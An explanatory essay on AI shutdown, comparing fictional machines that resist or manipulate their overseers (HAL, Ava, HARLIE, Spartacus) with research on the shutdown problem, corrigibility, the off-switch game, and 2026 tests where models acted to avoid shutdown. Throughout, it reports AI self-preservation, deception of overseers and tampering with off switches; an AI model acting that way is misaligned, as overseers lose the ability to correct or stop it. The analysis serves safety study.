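Life on Janus is pleasant at first, according to Daily Kos, which gives people a good reason to want the system, Spartacus, to succeed. When the interference begins, Spartacus doesn't understand what is happening to it, but it slowly becomes aware that something outside itself is responsible. Both sides escalate, and people start to die. A reader's review of *The Two Faces of Tomorrow* on LibraryThing notes that Spartacus can be a menace to people without knowing they exist, because it only has to discover by experiment that some action helps it achieve its goals. The same reader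 complains that the planners expect far too little of Spartacus, and says Linsay ignores Dyer's sound advice about defending the station. Linsay's final assault saves lives but doesn't achieve its aim.

Krantz left one switch out of his briefing. According to a reader on Goodreads, the President has secretly had a nuclear bomb placed on the station, and most of the people living there don't know about it. By Krantz's own rule, people have lost once blowing up Janus is the only way left to stop Spartacus. The bomb does not go off as planned, because Spartacus comes to see human beings as fellow intelligences and the fighting ends. As in *WarGames*, the happy ending comes from a change in the machine after the switches have failed.

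Readers have found weaknesses in the experiment. One on Goodreads thinks it odd that people attack Spartacus on purpose and are then shocked when it defends itself. The designers' reason is that people who could stop a machine built to resist them could presumably stop a more docile one. But a defeat on Janus would show only that they couldn't control a machine they had given a survival instinct and then provoked for weeks. Another Goodreads reader asks why nobody simply taught Spartacus what a human being is. That is a fair question, since the war in the book stops when Spartacus discovers this.

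Another difficulty, which Krantz doesn't mention in the briefing, is that Spartacus learns more about how people cut the power each time they do it. By the time the garrison reaches the last switch, Spartacus has learned from all the earlier ones, so the result can't show how well that switch would have worked if they had used it first. Testing the switches gently, one at a time, may be the worst way to use them.

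Putting the experiment in orbit protects Earth only as long as Spartacus stays there. Dark Horse's summary of Yukinobu Hoshino's manga version, *The Two Faces of Tomorrow*, raises the possibility that Spartacus will attack Earth, which no one mentions in Krantz's briefing. Even so, Dyer's basic idea is sound. He wants to find out whether people can stop the machine while civilisation does not yet depend on it, and he persuades a government to accept that they might not be able to.

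### Why the hero usually gets there in time

In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a "good story bias" in how people think about the future. He argued that if films and novels shape people's sense of which futures are plausible, people will overestimate the likelihood of the ones that make good stories. A film in which humanity dies out suddenly and without warning would be dull, even if that were a more likely end than a war against robots.

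The same selection applies to switches. If Bowman had disconnected HAL on the first attempt, there would have been no story. A switch that fails at once doesn't give a writer much more to work with, and Brown's story is only a page long. A long plot needs a switch that would work if someone could reach it, and obstacles that keep them from reaching it. It also helps if a camera can show the switch and one person can operate it. An audience can watch Bowman remove each module, but it would be much harder to film a company's staff checking its backup servers for leftover copies of an AI.

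Bostrom's argument suggests that films can mislead people about AI shutdown in two ways, though it doesn't prove that last-minute rescues are impossible. Uneventful shutdowns rarely become stories, so someone who learned about AI from films would probably expect machines to fight back more often than they do. The same person might also be too confident that somebody will reach the switch when a machine does fight back. Counting how often the hero succeeds in fiction can't correct either mistake, because writers chose those endings for reasons other than accuracy.

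Several of these works escape the pattern. The man in "Answer" reaches for the switch and dies. In *The Adolescence of P-1*, Burgess uses his switch and wrongly believes it worked, which is a more worrying failure because he has no reason to try again. In *Neuromancer*, the heroes are the ones who remove the safeguards. In *Colossus*, the builders left no usable switch.

Hogan avoids it for most of his book. His switches are layered, thousands of people operate them, and the characters discuss at length what each one would prove. But the ending falls back on it, with a secret bomb and a last-minute change of heart. Reader reviews suggest why other writers seldom try Hogan's approach. One reviewer, posting on both LibraryThing and Goodreads, liked that the characters thought about the consequences before building the machine, but lost interest during the middle third. Another complained that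 Dyer doesn't have the idea for the experiment until page 106, and decided to give the book away.

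## Whose side do the stories take when sponsors and scientists fall out?

The stories usually side with the scientist, whether the scientist wants to destroy the machine or save it. In *A for Andromeda* (1961), a scientist tries to destroy a computer that the British government wants to keep, and he turns out to be right because the computer is a threat. In *Short Circuit* (1986), a company wants to take apart a robot, and the scientist who tries to save it is right because the robot is a person. It is harder to tell who is right in *When HARLIE Was One* (1972) and *Ex Machina* (2014), because their machines have good reasons to deceive the people judging them.

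### The scientist with an axe

The astronomer Fred Hoyle and the television writer John Elliot wrote the seven-part BBC serial *A for Andromeda*, set about ten years in the future. A new radio telescope picks up a signal from the Andromeda galaxy. John Fleming, one of the telescope's designers, realises that the signal is a computer program, with instructions for building a more advanced computer to run it. The government builds that computer at Thorness, a military base in Scotland.

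At first the computer can do little except print instructions, and people decide whether to carry them out. The biologist Madeleine Dawnay follows the first set and creates a primitive one-eyed creature. Fleming suspects that the computer has plans of its own and discovers that two terminals beside its display can affect the brains of people standing near them. Nobody listens to him. A colleague, Christine, mesmerised by the machine, grips the terminals and dies of an electric shock. The computer then prints instructions for a human embryo. Fleming demands that the others kill it, but they let it grow, and it becomes a woman who looks exactly like Christine. They name her Andromeda.

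The government has a serious reason to continue. A foreign power has been firing missiles over Britain to show its strength, and Andromeda helps design a missile that brings one down. The government then wants to use her for industry as well as defence, and sells the rights to a healing enzyme she developed to a conglomerate called Intel (the real chip-maker did not exist yet). Fleming's case for stopping rests on one death, which might have been an accident, and a strong suspicion. Some of the audience tired of him too. A viewer in Scotland wrote to the BBC to complain about his "overacted hysterical outbursts".

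The government controls the switch, and when Fleming objects, it takes away his access to the computer. Dawnay, who now has doubts too, enters a program meant to convince the computer that Andromeda is dead. Andromeda finds and reverses the program, and the computer corrupts the enzyme formula, which makes Dawnay and her assistants ill. By the time the senior scientists agree they have to stop Andromeda, the military has taken over the project. Fleming gets into the computer room and destroys the machine with an axe. Andromeda, who has told him she is the computer's slave, burns the copies of the original message. The signal from space has already stopped, so nobody can record it again.

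The destruction looks complete, but in the sequel, *The Andromeda Breakthrough* (1962), Intel has built a duplicate. One of Fleming's colleagues had been leaking secrets from Thorness to the company. Fleming eventually brings the duplicate under human control. This makes destroying the original machine look less necessary than it did a year earlier, although nobody at Thorness knew how to control it and the military had stopped listening to the people who might have found out.

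Hoyle and Elliot also split the machine into two parts: a computer that remains a threat, and Andromeda, who gradually becomes a person. Fleming can therefore smash the computer without seeming to murder anyone. He then runs away with Andromeda, whom he had wanted to kill as an embryo, but she apparently dies when she falls into a deep pool as soldiers pursue them.

Martin Caidin's novel *The God Machine* (1968) takes the same side in an American setting. Steve Rand, a technician on a secret government AI project, discovers that the machine has become conscious and is trying to control people's minds, and he sets out to destroy it. The machines in both works can influence the people around them, which helps explain why one man sees a danger that others miss. It also makes a kill switch harder to rely on, because the people with the authority to use it may be under the machine's influence.

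### The scientist as protector

John Badham directed the comedy *Short Circuit* three years after *WarGames*. Newton Crosby and Ben Jabituya, robotics experts at the company NOVA, have designed robot soldiers for the US military but would prefer to find peaceful uses for them. A power surge from a lightning strike scrambles the programming of a robot called Number 5, which begins to think for itself and wanders off. Stephanie Speck, who looks after animals, takes it in. When Number 5 accidentally crushes a grasshopper, it learns what death is and concludes that it will die if NOVA takes it apart.

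NOVA's staff track Number 5 down and switch it off, but the robot turns itself back on during the journey to the laboratory and removes the tracking device. The law on factory emergency stops wouldn't allow a machine to restart itself like this.

The people at NOVA also disagree with each other. Howard Marner, who runs the company, wants the robot back so his staff can take it apart and rebuild it. His security chief, Skroeder, distrusts the robots and calls in the Army to destroy this one. Crosby asks for a careful recovery so he can find out what has changed. An Army missile hits a decoy that Number 5 built from spare parts. Marner, furious at losing his research and $11 million, fires Skroeder. Crosby resigns and leaves for Montana with Stephanie and the robot.

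Crosby's request to examine the robot is the most sensible proposal anyone makes, but he drops it once Number 5 convinces him it is alive, partly by laughing at a joke. The laugh may be good evidence of a mind, but it is little evidence of how a military robot with scrambled programming will behave next month. The audience has watched Number 5 with the grasshopper and trusts it. Marner hasn't seen that scene, and from what he knows, recalling a faulty weapon is responsible.

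In Caradog James's film *The Machine* (2013), Britain is close to war with China, and its Ministry of Defence wants a machine that can fight. The researcher Vincent McCarthy hopes the same technology will help his daughter Mary, who has a severe neurological disorder. He recruits Ava, an AI specialist. When she becomes suspicious of how the base treats wounded soldiers, its director, Thomson, has her murdered. McCarthy then builds an android with Ava's face and a scan of her brain. The android, Machine, regrets killing a man by accident and refuses orders she thinks are wrong.

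Thomson sees this conscience as a defect in a weapon. After Mary dies, he threatens to destroy the scans of her brain unless McCarthy removes Machine's consciousness. McCarthy takes a chip out of Machine's head and pretends that her consciousness is gone. Thomson breaks his promise and orders Machine to kill McCarthy. Another scientist discovers only afterwards that the operation was a sham, and that it disabled Machine's kill switch, the routines built to destroy her in an emergency.

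Thomson has the authority to use that switch but depends on McCarthy to maintain it. Any switch that only its builder understands has this weakness. An independent check before Thomson gave his order would have exposed the deception. Thomson also has a simpler switch at his desk, which shuts down half the base's cyborg soldiers before his aide, also a cyborg, overrides it. Machine corners Thomson, agrees not to kill him and then lobotomises him.

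In both films, the man who argues for control is someone the audience has other reasons to dislike. Skroeder is eager to shoot and Thomson is a murderer, but neither fact affects whether an army should be able to switch off its android. McCarthy escapes with Machine and a computer version of his daughter, which the film treats mostly as a happy ending. But he is the one who decided Machine was safe to release, and he is hardly impartial, since he built her in the image of a colleague he was grieving for.

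### A machine that has to pay its way

In David Gerrold's novel *When HARLIE Was One*, the company that built the computer HARLIE is considering turning it off, more because it costs a great deal and earns too little than because it is dangerous. HARLIE's closest ally is David Auberson, a psychologist responsible for guiding it from childhood to adulthood. While the directors look at the budget, Auberson has to consider whether HARLIE is human.

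HARLIE fights back by making itself useful. It designs an enormous new computer, the G.O.D. (Graphic Omniscient Device), which is supposed to answer questions that no existing machine can. The company would need HARLIE to operate it. The directors can't easily judge such a complicated design, so they depend on advice from HARLIE, which will be switched off if they reject the project. They approve it, and HARLIE survives.

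A machine that stays on only while it is profitable has a reason to tell its owners whatever will persuade them. If HARLIE had admitted it had nothing to sell, the company might well have switched it off. The directors needed someone who understood the plans and would lose nothing by rejecting them. That rules out HARLIE, and it also rules out Auberson, because he cares about HARLIE.

The profit test also makes sense only if HARLIE is not a person. A company may close an unprofitable project, but it may not kill an employee for losing money. If HARLIE is more like an employee, the directors have no right to vote on whether it lives, and they could not learn this from a budget review. The ending favours HARLIE and Auberson, though HARLIE's manoeuvring makes their victory uncomfortable. In some of Gerrold's later books, militaries routinely install HARLIE computers to run their warships.

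### One man with all the keys

In Alex Garland's film *Ex Machina*, Nathan is both the sponsor and the scientist, so the two can't fall out. He founded an internet search company, and he pays for the research, does it himself and decides when to shut down each robot. He invites Caleb, a programmer at his company, to spend a week at his remote house and judge whether his latest robot, Ava, has a mind. She shares her name with the researcher in *The Machine*, but the characters are unrelated.

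Nathan tells Caleb that he will soon replace Ava with a better model, keeping her body but erasing her memories. Caleb finds recordings of earlier robots, including one that smashes her own arms against a door while trying to get out, and he decides to help Ava escape. The doors of the house lock whenever the power fails, and Ava has learned to cause power cuts. Caleb secretly changes the security program so that the doors will open during the next one.

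Nathan then reveals that he chose Caleb to test whether Ava could manipulate someone into freeing her. He believes he has uncovered their plan in time, but Caleb has already reprogrammed the doors. Ava gets out, kills Nathan with the help of another robot, and leaves Caleb trapped in the house.

Caleb is right that Ava wants to live and that Nathan is about to destroy whatever makes her Ava, but Nathan is right that she is using Caleb. The ending vindicates neither man, because Nathan's cruelty gives Ava a reason to kill him, and Caleb releases her out of sympathy without asking what she will do next.

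In *Ex Machina*, Nathan's project has an outside examiner, a series of tests and recordings of what happened to earlier models. But Nathan chose Caleb as the examiner, lied to him about the test and had him sign a confidentiality agreement. When Caleb sees the recordings, he has nobody to report them to, so he can only keep quiet or break Ava out. Nathan is the only other person who can control the doors, and he drinks so heavily that Caleb can take his key card while he is unconscious.

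### The switch hidden from HAL's creator

*2010* begins nine years after Bowman disconnected HAL. An American and Soviet crew travels to Jupiter to find out what went wrong. With them are Heywood Floyd, a former official who was involved in the first mission, and HAL's creator, Dr Chandra, who restarts the computer. Chandra discovers that HAL had secret orders to hide the discovery of an alien monolith from Bowman and Poole. These conflicted with its basic programming, which required it to report information accurately, and the conflict drove it to something like a paranoid breakdown. In the film, Chandra says "HAL was told to lie by people who find it easy to lie", a line quoted in the online film study *2001*.

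The two versions differ on who gave those orders. In Clarke's 1982 novel, they came directly from Floyd, according to LIMSWiki's *HAL (robot)*. In Peter Hyams's 1984 film, they came from the National Security Council, and Floyd says he knew nothing about them, although his signature is on them. Mind Matters (2026) describes his anger as genuine, because the government had made him the scapegoat for the failed mission. This makes the film's Floyd easier to like, but he hides a kill switch from Chandra in both versions.

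Clarke introduces the switch in a chapter of *2010: Odyssey Two* called "Guillotine". Floyd asks the engineer Walter Curnow to fit a small blade where the main power line enters HAL's central processor, inside the cable casing, where only a deliberate search would find it. The blade doesn't conduct electricity, so it can cut the cable without causing a short circuit. Floyd will trigger it with a remote control in a red pocket calculator. He isn't sure of its range, but expects it to work if the two ships are within a couple of miles of each other. He plans to tell the captain about the device, and is really hiding it only from Chandra.

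According to Engadget's *Movie Gadget Friday* (2008), the user of the film's version enters nine nines, then presses the square root key and the integer key. Unlike a factory emergency stop, this takes eleven key presses on a disguised control that almost nobody knows about. The device is secret because HAL can't guard against something it doesn't know about, and Chandra might remove it if he knew. But secrecy also makes regular testing difficult, and it means Floyd is hiding the blade from Chandra, the person who knows HAL best.

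In the film, the crew has to leave Jupiter early. They plan to use HAL's ship, *Discovery*, as a booster rocket and then abandon it with HAL on board. As Mind Matters' *2010* (2026) recounts, they decide not to tell HAL, even though secret orders caused the disaster the last time. During the countdown, HAL notices that something strange is happening to Jupiter and recommends stopping to study it. Chandra argues with it, then tells it the truth, including that it will probably be destroyed. HAL goes ahead with the launch. Afterwards, Chandra hands Floyd the cutting device, which Chandra had found, so the remote control Floyd had been carrying for it might no longer have worked.

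Mind Matters calls Chandra's actions, strictly speaking, "terrible", because the whole crew would have died if he had been wrong about HAL. That is a fair criticism of his decision to interfere with the switch, which he had no right to make for everybody, but a weaker objection to his telling HAL the truth. The crew needed HAL to carry out the launch, so its cooperation was more useful at that moment than Floyd's blade, which could have stranded them by cutting HAL's power during the countdown. In the novel, too, HAL helps the crew escape, and Bowman, now a being without a body, arranges for HAL to join him in that form.

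### Person or threat

The table compares the alignments and lists the two versions of *2010* separately. Six stories are too few to show how common each alignment is in fiction, but they cover a wide range.

| Work | Who holds the switch | What the sponsor wants | Is the machine shown as a person? | Whom the ending favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A for Andromeda* | The government, then the military | Missiles and industrial products | Andromeda is, the computer isn't | Fleming, who destroys it |
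| *Short Circuit* | NOVA, until the robot restarts itself | Its property back, or a wreck | Yes | Crosby, Stephanie and the robot |
| *The Machine* | Thomson, who relies on McCarthy | An obedient weapon | Yes | McCarthy and Machine |
| *When HARLIE Was One* | The company's directors | A profit | Probably | HARLIE and Auberson, uneasily |
| *Ex Machina* | Nathan | Proof that he has built a mind | Yes, and a dangerous one | No human being |
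| *2010* (novel) | Floyd, in secret | Secrecy, then a safe return | Yes | Chandra and HAL |
| *2010* (film) | Floyd, until Chandra finds the device | Secrecy, then a safe return | Partly | Chandra |

In most of these stories, how the audience judges the other characters depends on whether the machine is a person. If it is a person, switching it off looks like killing, and the people who monitor it look like jailers. If it is a threat, anyone who trusts it looks naive, as Dawnay does when she follows the computer's first instructions and Forbin does in the film of *Colossus*. The audience usually sees what the machine is like, but the characters have to decide without knowing, so their decision can be reasonable on the evidence they have even if it turns out to be wrong.

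Ava in *Ex Machina* is both a person and dangerous, which shows that whether a machine is a person and whether it is dangerous are separate questions. Most societies have ways to restrain dangerous people that fall well short of killing them. Oversight doesn't have to be oppressive either. Airline pilots have rights as persons, but they must still pass medical examinations and regular skill tests, and they can lose permission to fly if they fail.

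Whether shutdown is killing also depends on what the sponsor intends to do. HAL begs Bowman not to disconnect it in *2001*, but Chandra brings it back nine years later, so the shutdown turns out to be more like a long anaesthetic than a death. Number 5, which is afraid of being taken apart, also survives being deactivated. Nathan plans to erase Ava's memories, and Thomson wants to remove Machine's consciousness while keeping a body that can fight. These plans are much closer to killing because they would destroy the character even if the machine kept running. If these machines are persons, even a pause that preserves their memories would need a justification, especially if nobody intended to end it. But a pause would leave time to correct a mistake about whether a machine is a person.

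Hardly anyone in the stories looks for an option like that, and few people outside the project get a say. Christine's death at Thorness would be a good reason to stop work and bring in an inspector, but the investigator who comes, Judy Adamson of the Ministry of Defence, is looking for the person leaking secrets. *Short Circuit* has a senator, but she doesn't help decide what happens to Number 5. HARLIE's future depends on directors who want to know whether it will make money. In *The Machine*, a soldier's mother waits outside the base for months to learn what happened to her son. No court or official helps her, and she waits until McCarthy brings her the records at the end.

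Ordinary procedures could have changed several of these plots. If the officials in *2010* had been required to show Chandra new orders for HAL, he could have warned them about the conflict before the first crew left Earth. Routine testing on *Discovery* would have revealed that Floyd's blade was missing. At Thorness, the government could have put off making the embryo until someone had investigated Christine's death. Even after Andromeda designed the missile, the government could have declined to put her to work for industry. For much of the story the computer needed people to carry out its plans, so the government had options between doing everything the machine asked and letting Fleming destroy it with an axe.

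Secrecy is a plausible reason why inspectors and courts are missing from these stories. Thorness and Thomson's underground laboratory are secret military sites, and Nathan's house is so remote that visitors arrive by helicopter. *The Machine* is partly about what officials do when nobody can check on them. But secrecy doesn't explain why the people inside these projects so rarely consider a limited restriction. Crosby's request for a careful examination comes closest, and he forgets about it as soon as the robot befriends him.

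## Would a real AI system resist being switched off?

A real AI system might resist being switched off, and it would not have to be conscious or afraid to do so. In films the motive is usually fear or hatred. HAL pleads with Bowman, and Skynet treats its operators as enemies. Researchers who study shutdown start instead from the fact that a machine can't finish a task after someone has switched it off. How much reason this gives a system to resist depends on its goals and on how certain it is about them. For today's language models, resistance may also depend on the stories in their training data.

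### A motive without fear

Suppose a robot's only goal is to fetch coffee, and it picks whichever plan gives the best chance of the coffee arriving. Being switched off on the way would lower that chance, so if the robot can easily disable its off switch, it will pick a plan that includes doing so. Death plays no part in this calculation. The same reasoning applies to sorting parcels or proving theorems, because a shutdown gets in the way of nearly any task. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro made this argument in 2008. Philosophers call the general pattern instrumental convergence, meaning that very different goals lead to the same intermediate step.

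In *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policy makers, Eden (2016) similarly distinguishes fiction from research. He writes that the serious worry about AI is indifference, and dismisses the malevolent machines of *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* as a fairy tale that has confused the debate. An indifferent machine would block its off switch because the switch was an obstacle to its goal, just as it would push aside a chair in its way. Hogan's Spartacus is closer to this idea than most fictional computers, because it fights for its power supply before it knows that people exist.

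The argument is easy to overstate, though. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that a machine may have several goals. If one of the robot's goals is to do what people ask, blocking the switch helps it fetch the coffee but defeats that other goal, and the outcome depends on how much weight each goal carries. Thorstad also finds a gap in using the argument to predict the end of humanity. Such a catastrophe would interfere with many goals, including fetching coffee for somebody, so a machine would need a reason to go ahead despite that.

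Alexander Turner and colleagues gave the argument a mathematical form in 2021 by asking what holds across most possible goals. For example, a machine might face two paths, one leading to shutdown and the other to a choice of three other end points. If someone gave the four outcomes values at random, the best one would lie on the second path three times out of four, so most goals would favour staying on. But developers don't choose a machine's goal at random. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes this kind of objection, arguing that a result about most of the ways to rearrange a machine's values is little help in predicting how a machine with particular values will behave.

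### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) used a small mathematical model to try to work out what kind of machine would leave its off switch alone. One of them, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, had already summed up the instrumental argument by saying that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Their model is a game in the economist's sense, in which a human and a robot each make one decision.

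The robot moves first and has three options. It can take a proposed action without consulting the human, or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also defer, announcing the action and waiting for the human to allow it or press the off switch. The robot aims to get the best result for the human, but it isn't certain whether the action would be good for her.

Suppose a robot is considering an action that is worth +10 to a human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot defers to her and she never errs, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot therefore does best by letting her control the off switch. It benefits because her decision to press the switch reveals that the action would have been a mistake.

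Real people make mistakes. Let *e* be the probability that the human makes the wrong choice, either stopping a good action or allowing a bad one. Deferring is now worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e*, or 6 − 10*e*. This beats acting at once only if *e* is below 0.4. If she decides by tossing a coin, deferring is worth 1, half as much as acting, because her choice carries no information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a switch pressed at random to a lightning strike.

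The table repeats the calculation for machines that are more confident that the action is good.

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring | Deferring is better if the human errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 − 10*e* | less than 40% of the time |
| 90% | 8 | 9 − 10*e* | less than 10% of the time |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 − 10*e* | less than 1% of the time |
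| 100% | 10 | 10 − 10*e* | never |

In this example, deferring is better only if the human is wrong less often than the machine would be if it acted alone. A machine that is certain of +10 does worse by deferring to any fallible human. HAL belongs in the bottom row because it blames its own wrong diagnosis on human error.

A flat error rate is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead assume that people err mostly when little is at stake, which makes deferring to them more attractive for important decisions. They also argue that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not let the child switch it off, since the car knows roughly what it is supposed to do and the child doesn't. The model therefore doesn't justify obeying anyone who can reach the switch, and somebody has to decide whose judgement counts.

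Engineers could not solve the problem just by making every machine very unsure of itself, because an unsure machine keeps stopping to ask or chooses badly among the things it could propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the resulting loss grows with the number of possible actions. They also concede that their result depends on the switch being the machine's only source of information about what the human wants. If it had another source, the machine might do better to disable the switch, find out what it needed to know, and then decide for itself.

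### Sure of the wrong thing

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues introduced the term "corrigibility" to AI research in *Corrigibility* (2015), a year before the off-switch game appeared, and expressed doubt that uncertainty would be enough. By their definition, a corrigible system must tolerate correction and shutdown and must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should also repair its safety measures, or at least report when they break, and must make sure that any new systems it builds are correctable too. A machine that copied itself elsewhere before obeying its off switch would fail the last condition.

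One proposed example is a machine designed to maximise people's inner satisfaction. It studies people to learn what satisfies them, and may become unsure whether stimulants or opiates work better. But it has no doubt that it should drug people, because the programmers wrote that mistake into the rule it uses to learn. If they told it how unhappy they were with its behaviour, expecting it to stop, it would treat their complaint as more data about satisfaction and would resist any attempt to turn it off.

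*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) illustrates this worry with a calculation. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the family of models that includes the off-switch game.) A machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 to the human and a gamble worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. The human knows which it will be. In one machine out of ten, a programmer's sign error makes the machine count the possible loss as a large gain. The faulty machine takes the gamble whatever the human advises, because it values both possible outcomes above 1. The loss of 50 therefore occurs in 5 per cent of games, which subtracts 2.5 from the average payoff, more than the other games can add to it.

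An off switch does not help with the faulty machine if the machine can decide whether to obey, because it is certain that stopping would be a mistake. Carey then makes obedience automatic, so a shutdown order overrides the machine's calculations. The human can now ask for the safe action and stop any machine that does something else. She gets 1 from each of the nine sound machines and nothing from the tenth, an average of 0.9. The override also needs protection, because it fails if the machine can take the gamble in a way that bypasses the switch. Still, Carey concludes that the theorems about uncertain machines are "no substitute for a working shutdown button".

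This is a strong objection, because people need an off switch most when something else has gone wrong. The off-switch game shows that a well-designed machine would let people correct it, but a badly designed one might not, and the designers may not know which they have built. Factory rules treat an emergency stop as a backup to other safeguards because those safeguards can fail. A backup for an AI system would likewise need to work when the system itself is faulty.

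### Paying a machine to stop

Another approach is to reward the machine for shutting down when someone presses the button. Soares and colleagues show that the size of the reward is hard to choose. Suppose a machine expects to score 10 points if it keeps working, there is an even chance that someone will press the button, and the machine could block the button by losing 1 point. If shutting down earns 5, the machine averages 7.5 by leaving the button alone and 9 by blocking it, so it blocks it. If shutting down earns 20, the machine does better by getting somebody to press the button, and the surest way to do that is to do something alarming.

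If the reward is exactly 10, the machine gains nothing either way. But Carey shows that if the machine could gain even a tiny benefit by taking the button apart and reusing the components, it would do so. Soares and colleagues also consider simply adding penalties for tampering inadequate, because a penalty leaves the motive in place and gives the machine a reason to look for forms of tampering that the penalty doesn't cover. They compare this to fixing a toaster that burns the bread by installing a refrigerating element.

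In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that the difficulty is general. In Thorstad's account of the result, Thornley imagines a machine that can leave its shutdown button alone, stop people from pressing it, or press it itself. Six assumptions, most of them standard in decision theory, imply that the machine will reliably prevent people from pressing the button if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and will reliably press the button itself if it has the opposite preference. A machine that is good at its job will usually expect to achieve more by staying on.

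Thornley assumes, among other things, that the machine cares only about the results, and not about whether it tampered with the shutdown button to get them. Thorstad begins his reply with the example of his dog, which wants to eat things it finds on walks but drops them when told to. The dog's preference depends on whether it has heard the command, and a machine could likewise prefer to keep working unless someone asks it to stop. The comparison explains obedience better than it explains why a machine would let people give the order in the first place, since a dog that expects the command may run off with what it has found before its owner can speak.

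Thornley proposes training machines to have preferences only between courses of action of the same length. Such a machine would choose the better of two ways to spend an hour, but it would have no preference between working for one hour and working for two, so it would have no reason to put effort into staying switched on. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) tries to combine such gaps in a machine's preferences with the uncertainty of the off-switch game. Thorstad objects that technical solutions to the shutdown problem make machines perform considerably worse. A company would have to accept that worse performance to protect against behaviour it might never have seen.

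### The "kill switch" of 2016

Also in 2016, Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford University published *Safely Interruptible Agents*. They assume that people already have a working button and study what a machine learns from having people press it. News reports called the paper a kill switch for AI, though it does not contain one.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" describes a robot that can sort boxes indoors or fetch more valuable ones from outside. When it rains, people stop the robot and carry it in. Suppose fetching a box earns 3 points, sorting one earns 2, and people interrupt half the trips outside, so that trips earn 1.5 points on average. A robot that learns from these averages will stay indoors, even though nobody wanted to discourage it from going out on dry days. With a different pattern of interruptions, a robot might learn to avoid places where people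 can reach it.

Their solution is to treat an interruption as a period when somebody else chooses the robot's actions. Some learning methods, known as off-policy methods, judge a step by the best thing the machine could do next, whatever it actually does. A robot that learns this way still values the trip outside at 3 points, because the decision to turn back wasn't its own. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the result, such a machine can learn the best behaviour as if nobody had interfered, provided people don't interrupt it too often. If they stopped every trip, it would never learn what a trip was worth.

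This property is useful in a machine that learns by trial and error while people supervise it. But it doesn't make the button harder to disable, or help with a machine that ignores the button for some other reason. The newspapers' name for the property described the part of the problem that Orseau and Armstrong had assumed was already solved.

### Do models imitate the stories?

Some AI models have acted to avoid shutdown in tests, as Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Teaching Claude Why*, an account of safety research at Anthropic. Thorstad considers the evidence from such tests too limited to show what a model would do if a catastrophe were at stake. The tests also don't establish why a model would resist. It might be pursuing a goal, like the coffee robot, or copying a character.

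There is reason to suspect that these models are copying their training text. In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection that includes novels, film summaries and essays about dangerous AI. Later stages, known as post-training, teach it to behave as a helpful assistant. If a tester then describes a company that is about to replace its AI, the model may continue the scene the way such scenes usually go. The Next Web (2026) gave this explanation for Anthropic's findings, quoting the company's statement that the source of the behaviour was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

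Kutasov and colleagues are more cautious, and mainly blame gaps in the safety training of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. That training was almost entirely conversations, whereas the tests had the model use tools. The researchers think that in this unfamiliar situation Claude fell back on expectations of how an AI behaves that it had learned in pretraining, "most likely" from science fiction. One piece of evidence is that the model behaved worse when the AI in the test scenario had a name other than Claude, as if its safety training applied less when it was playing a different AI.

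They also trained models on new stories in which an AI follows the principles that Anthropic has written for Claude. The stories were not about the situations in the tests, but combining them with a large set of documents about those principles reduced the rate of harmful behaviour in one test from 65 to 19 per cent. This shows that stories can help change how a model behaves, but it doesn't prove that bad stories caused the harmful behaviour. A much smaller set of ordinary conversations, in which the model advised people facing ethical dilemmas, worked even better in a related group of tests, cutting the rate from 22 per cent to about 1.

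Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, came closer to testing the cause. They trained several small language models from scratch, using the same methods but different text about AI. One model learned from ordinary web text. Another learned from web text with most discussion of AI filtered out, including passages about sinister fictional machines such as HAL. Two more learned from the ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, about 1 per cent of the total, about AI systems in high-stakes situations. One model's documents showed the systems behaving badly, and the other's showed them behaving well. The researchers then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions and counted how often it picked the harmful one. They had written the artificial documents to match one group of scenarios and kept a second group separate to see whether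 any effect carried over.

| Text about AI in the training data | Harmful choices, matched questions | Harmful choices, separate questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good documents had by far the largest effect, and it lasted through post-training. When the researchers told the finished models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained on good documents chose the harmful action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the one trained on ordinary text. The bad documents raised harmful choices by only six points on the matched questions and not at all on the others, and choosing at random would give 50 per cent anyway. After post-training, the model trained on them throughout did better than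 the ordinary one. But when the researchers added bad documents only near the end of pretraining, harmful choices rose to between 60 and 74 per cent across the two groups of questions, and the models were still worse than the ordinary one after post-training.

The case against science fiction is weaker than the case against writing about AI in general. The filter removed news and safety research along with the novels, so the second row doesn't show which of them mattered. The artificial documents also took many forms, from research papers to film plots. Tice and colleagues tested fiction by itself by rewriting out-of-copyright books to include a kindly AI, such as a steadfast artificial companion for Huckleberry Finn. These stories worked much less well than documents that dealt directly with high-stakes decisions. The researchers suggest this may be because a story spends most of its words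 on plot and scenery, or because a small model can't apply a lesson from a story like Huckleberry Finn's to a decision about its own replacement.

Anthropic had better results with stories, perhaps because its models were more capable or because its stories explained the characters' reasons at length. Neither team compared two models that differed only in whether they had been trained on science fiction, which is the comparison needed to answer the question. The models that Tice and colleagues built were also much less capable than the best ones, and a model that picks the bad answer from two options may not be able to act on it.

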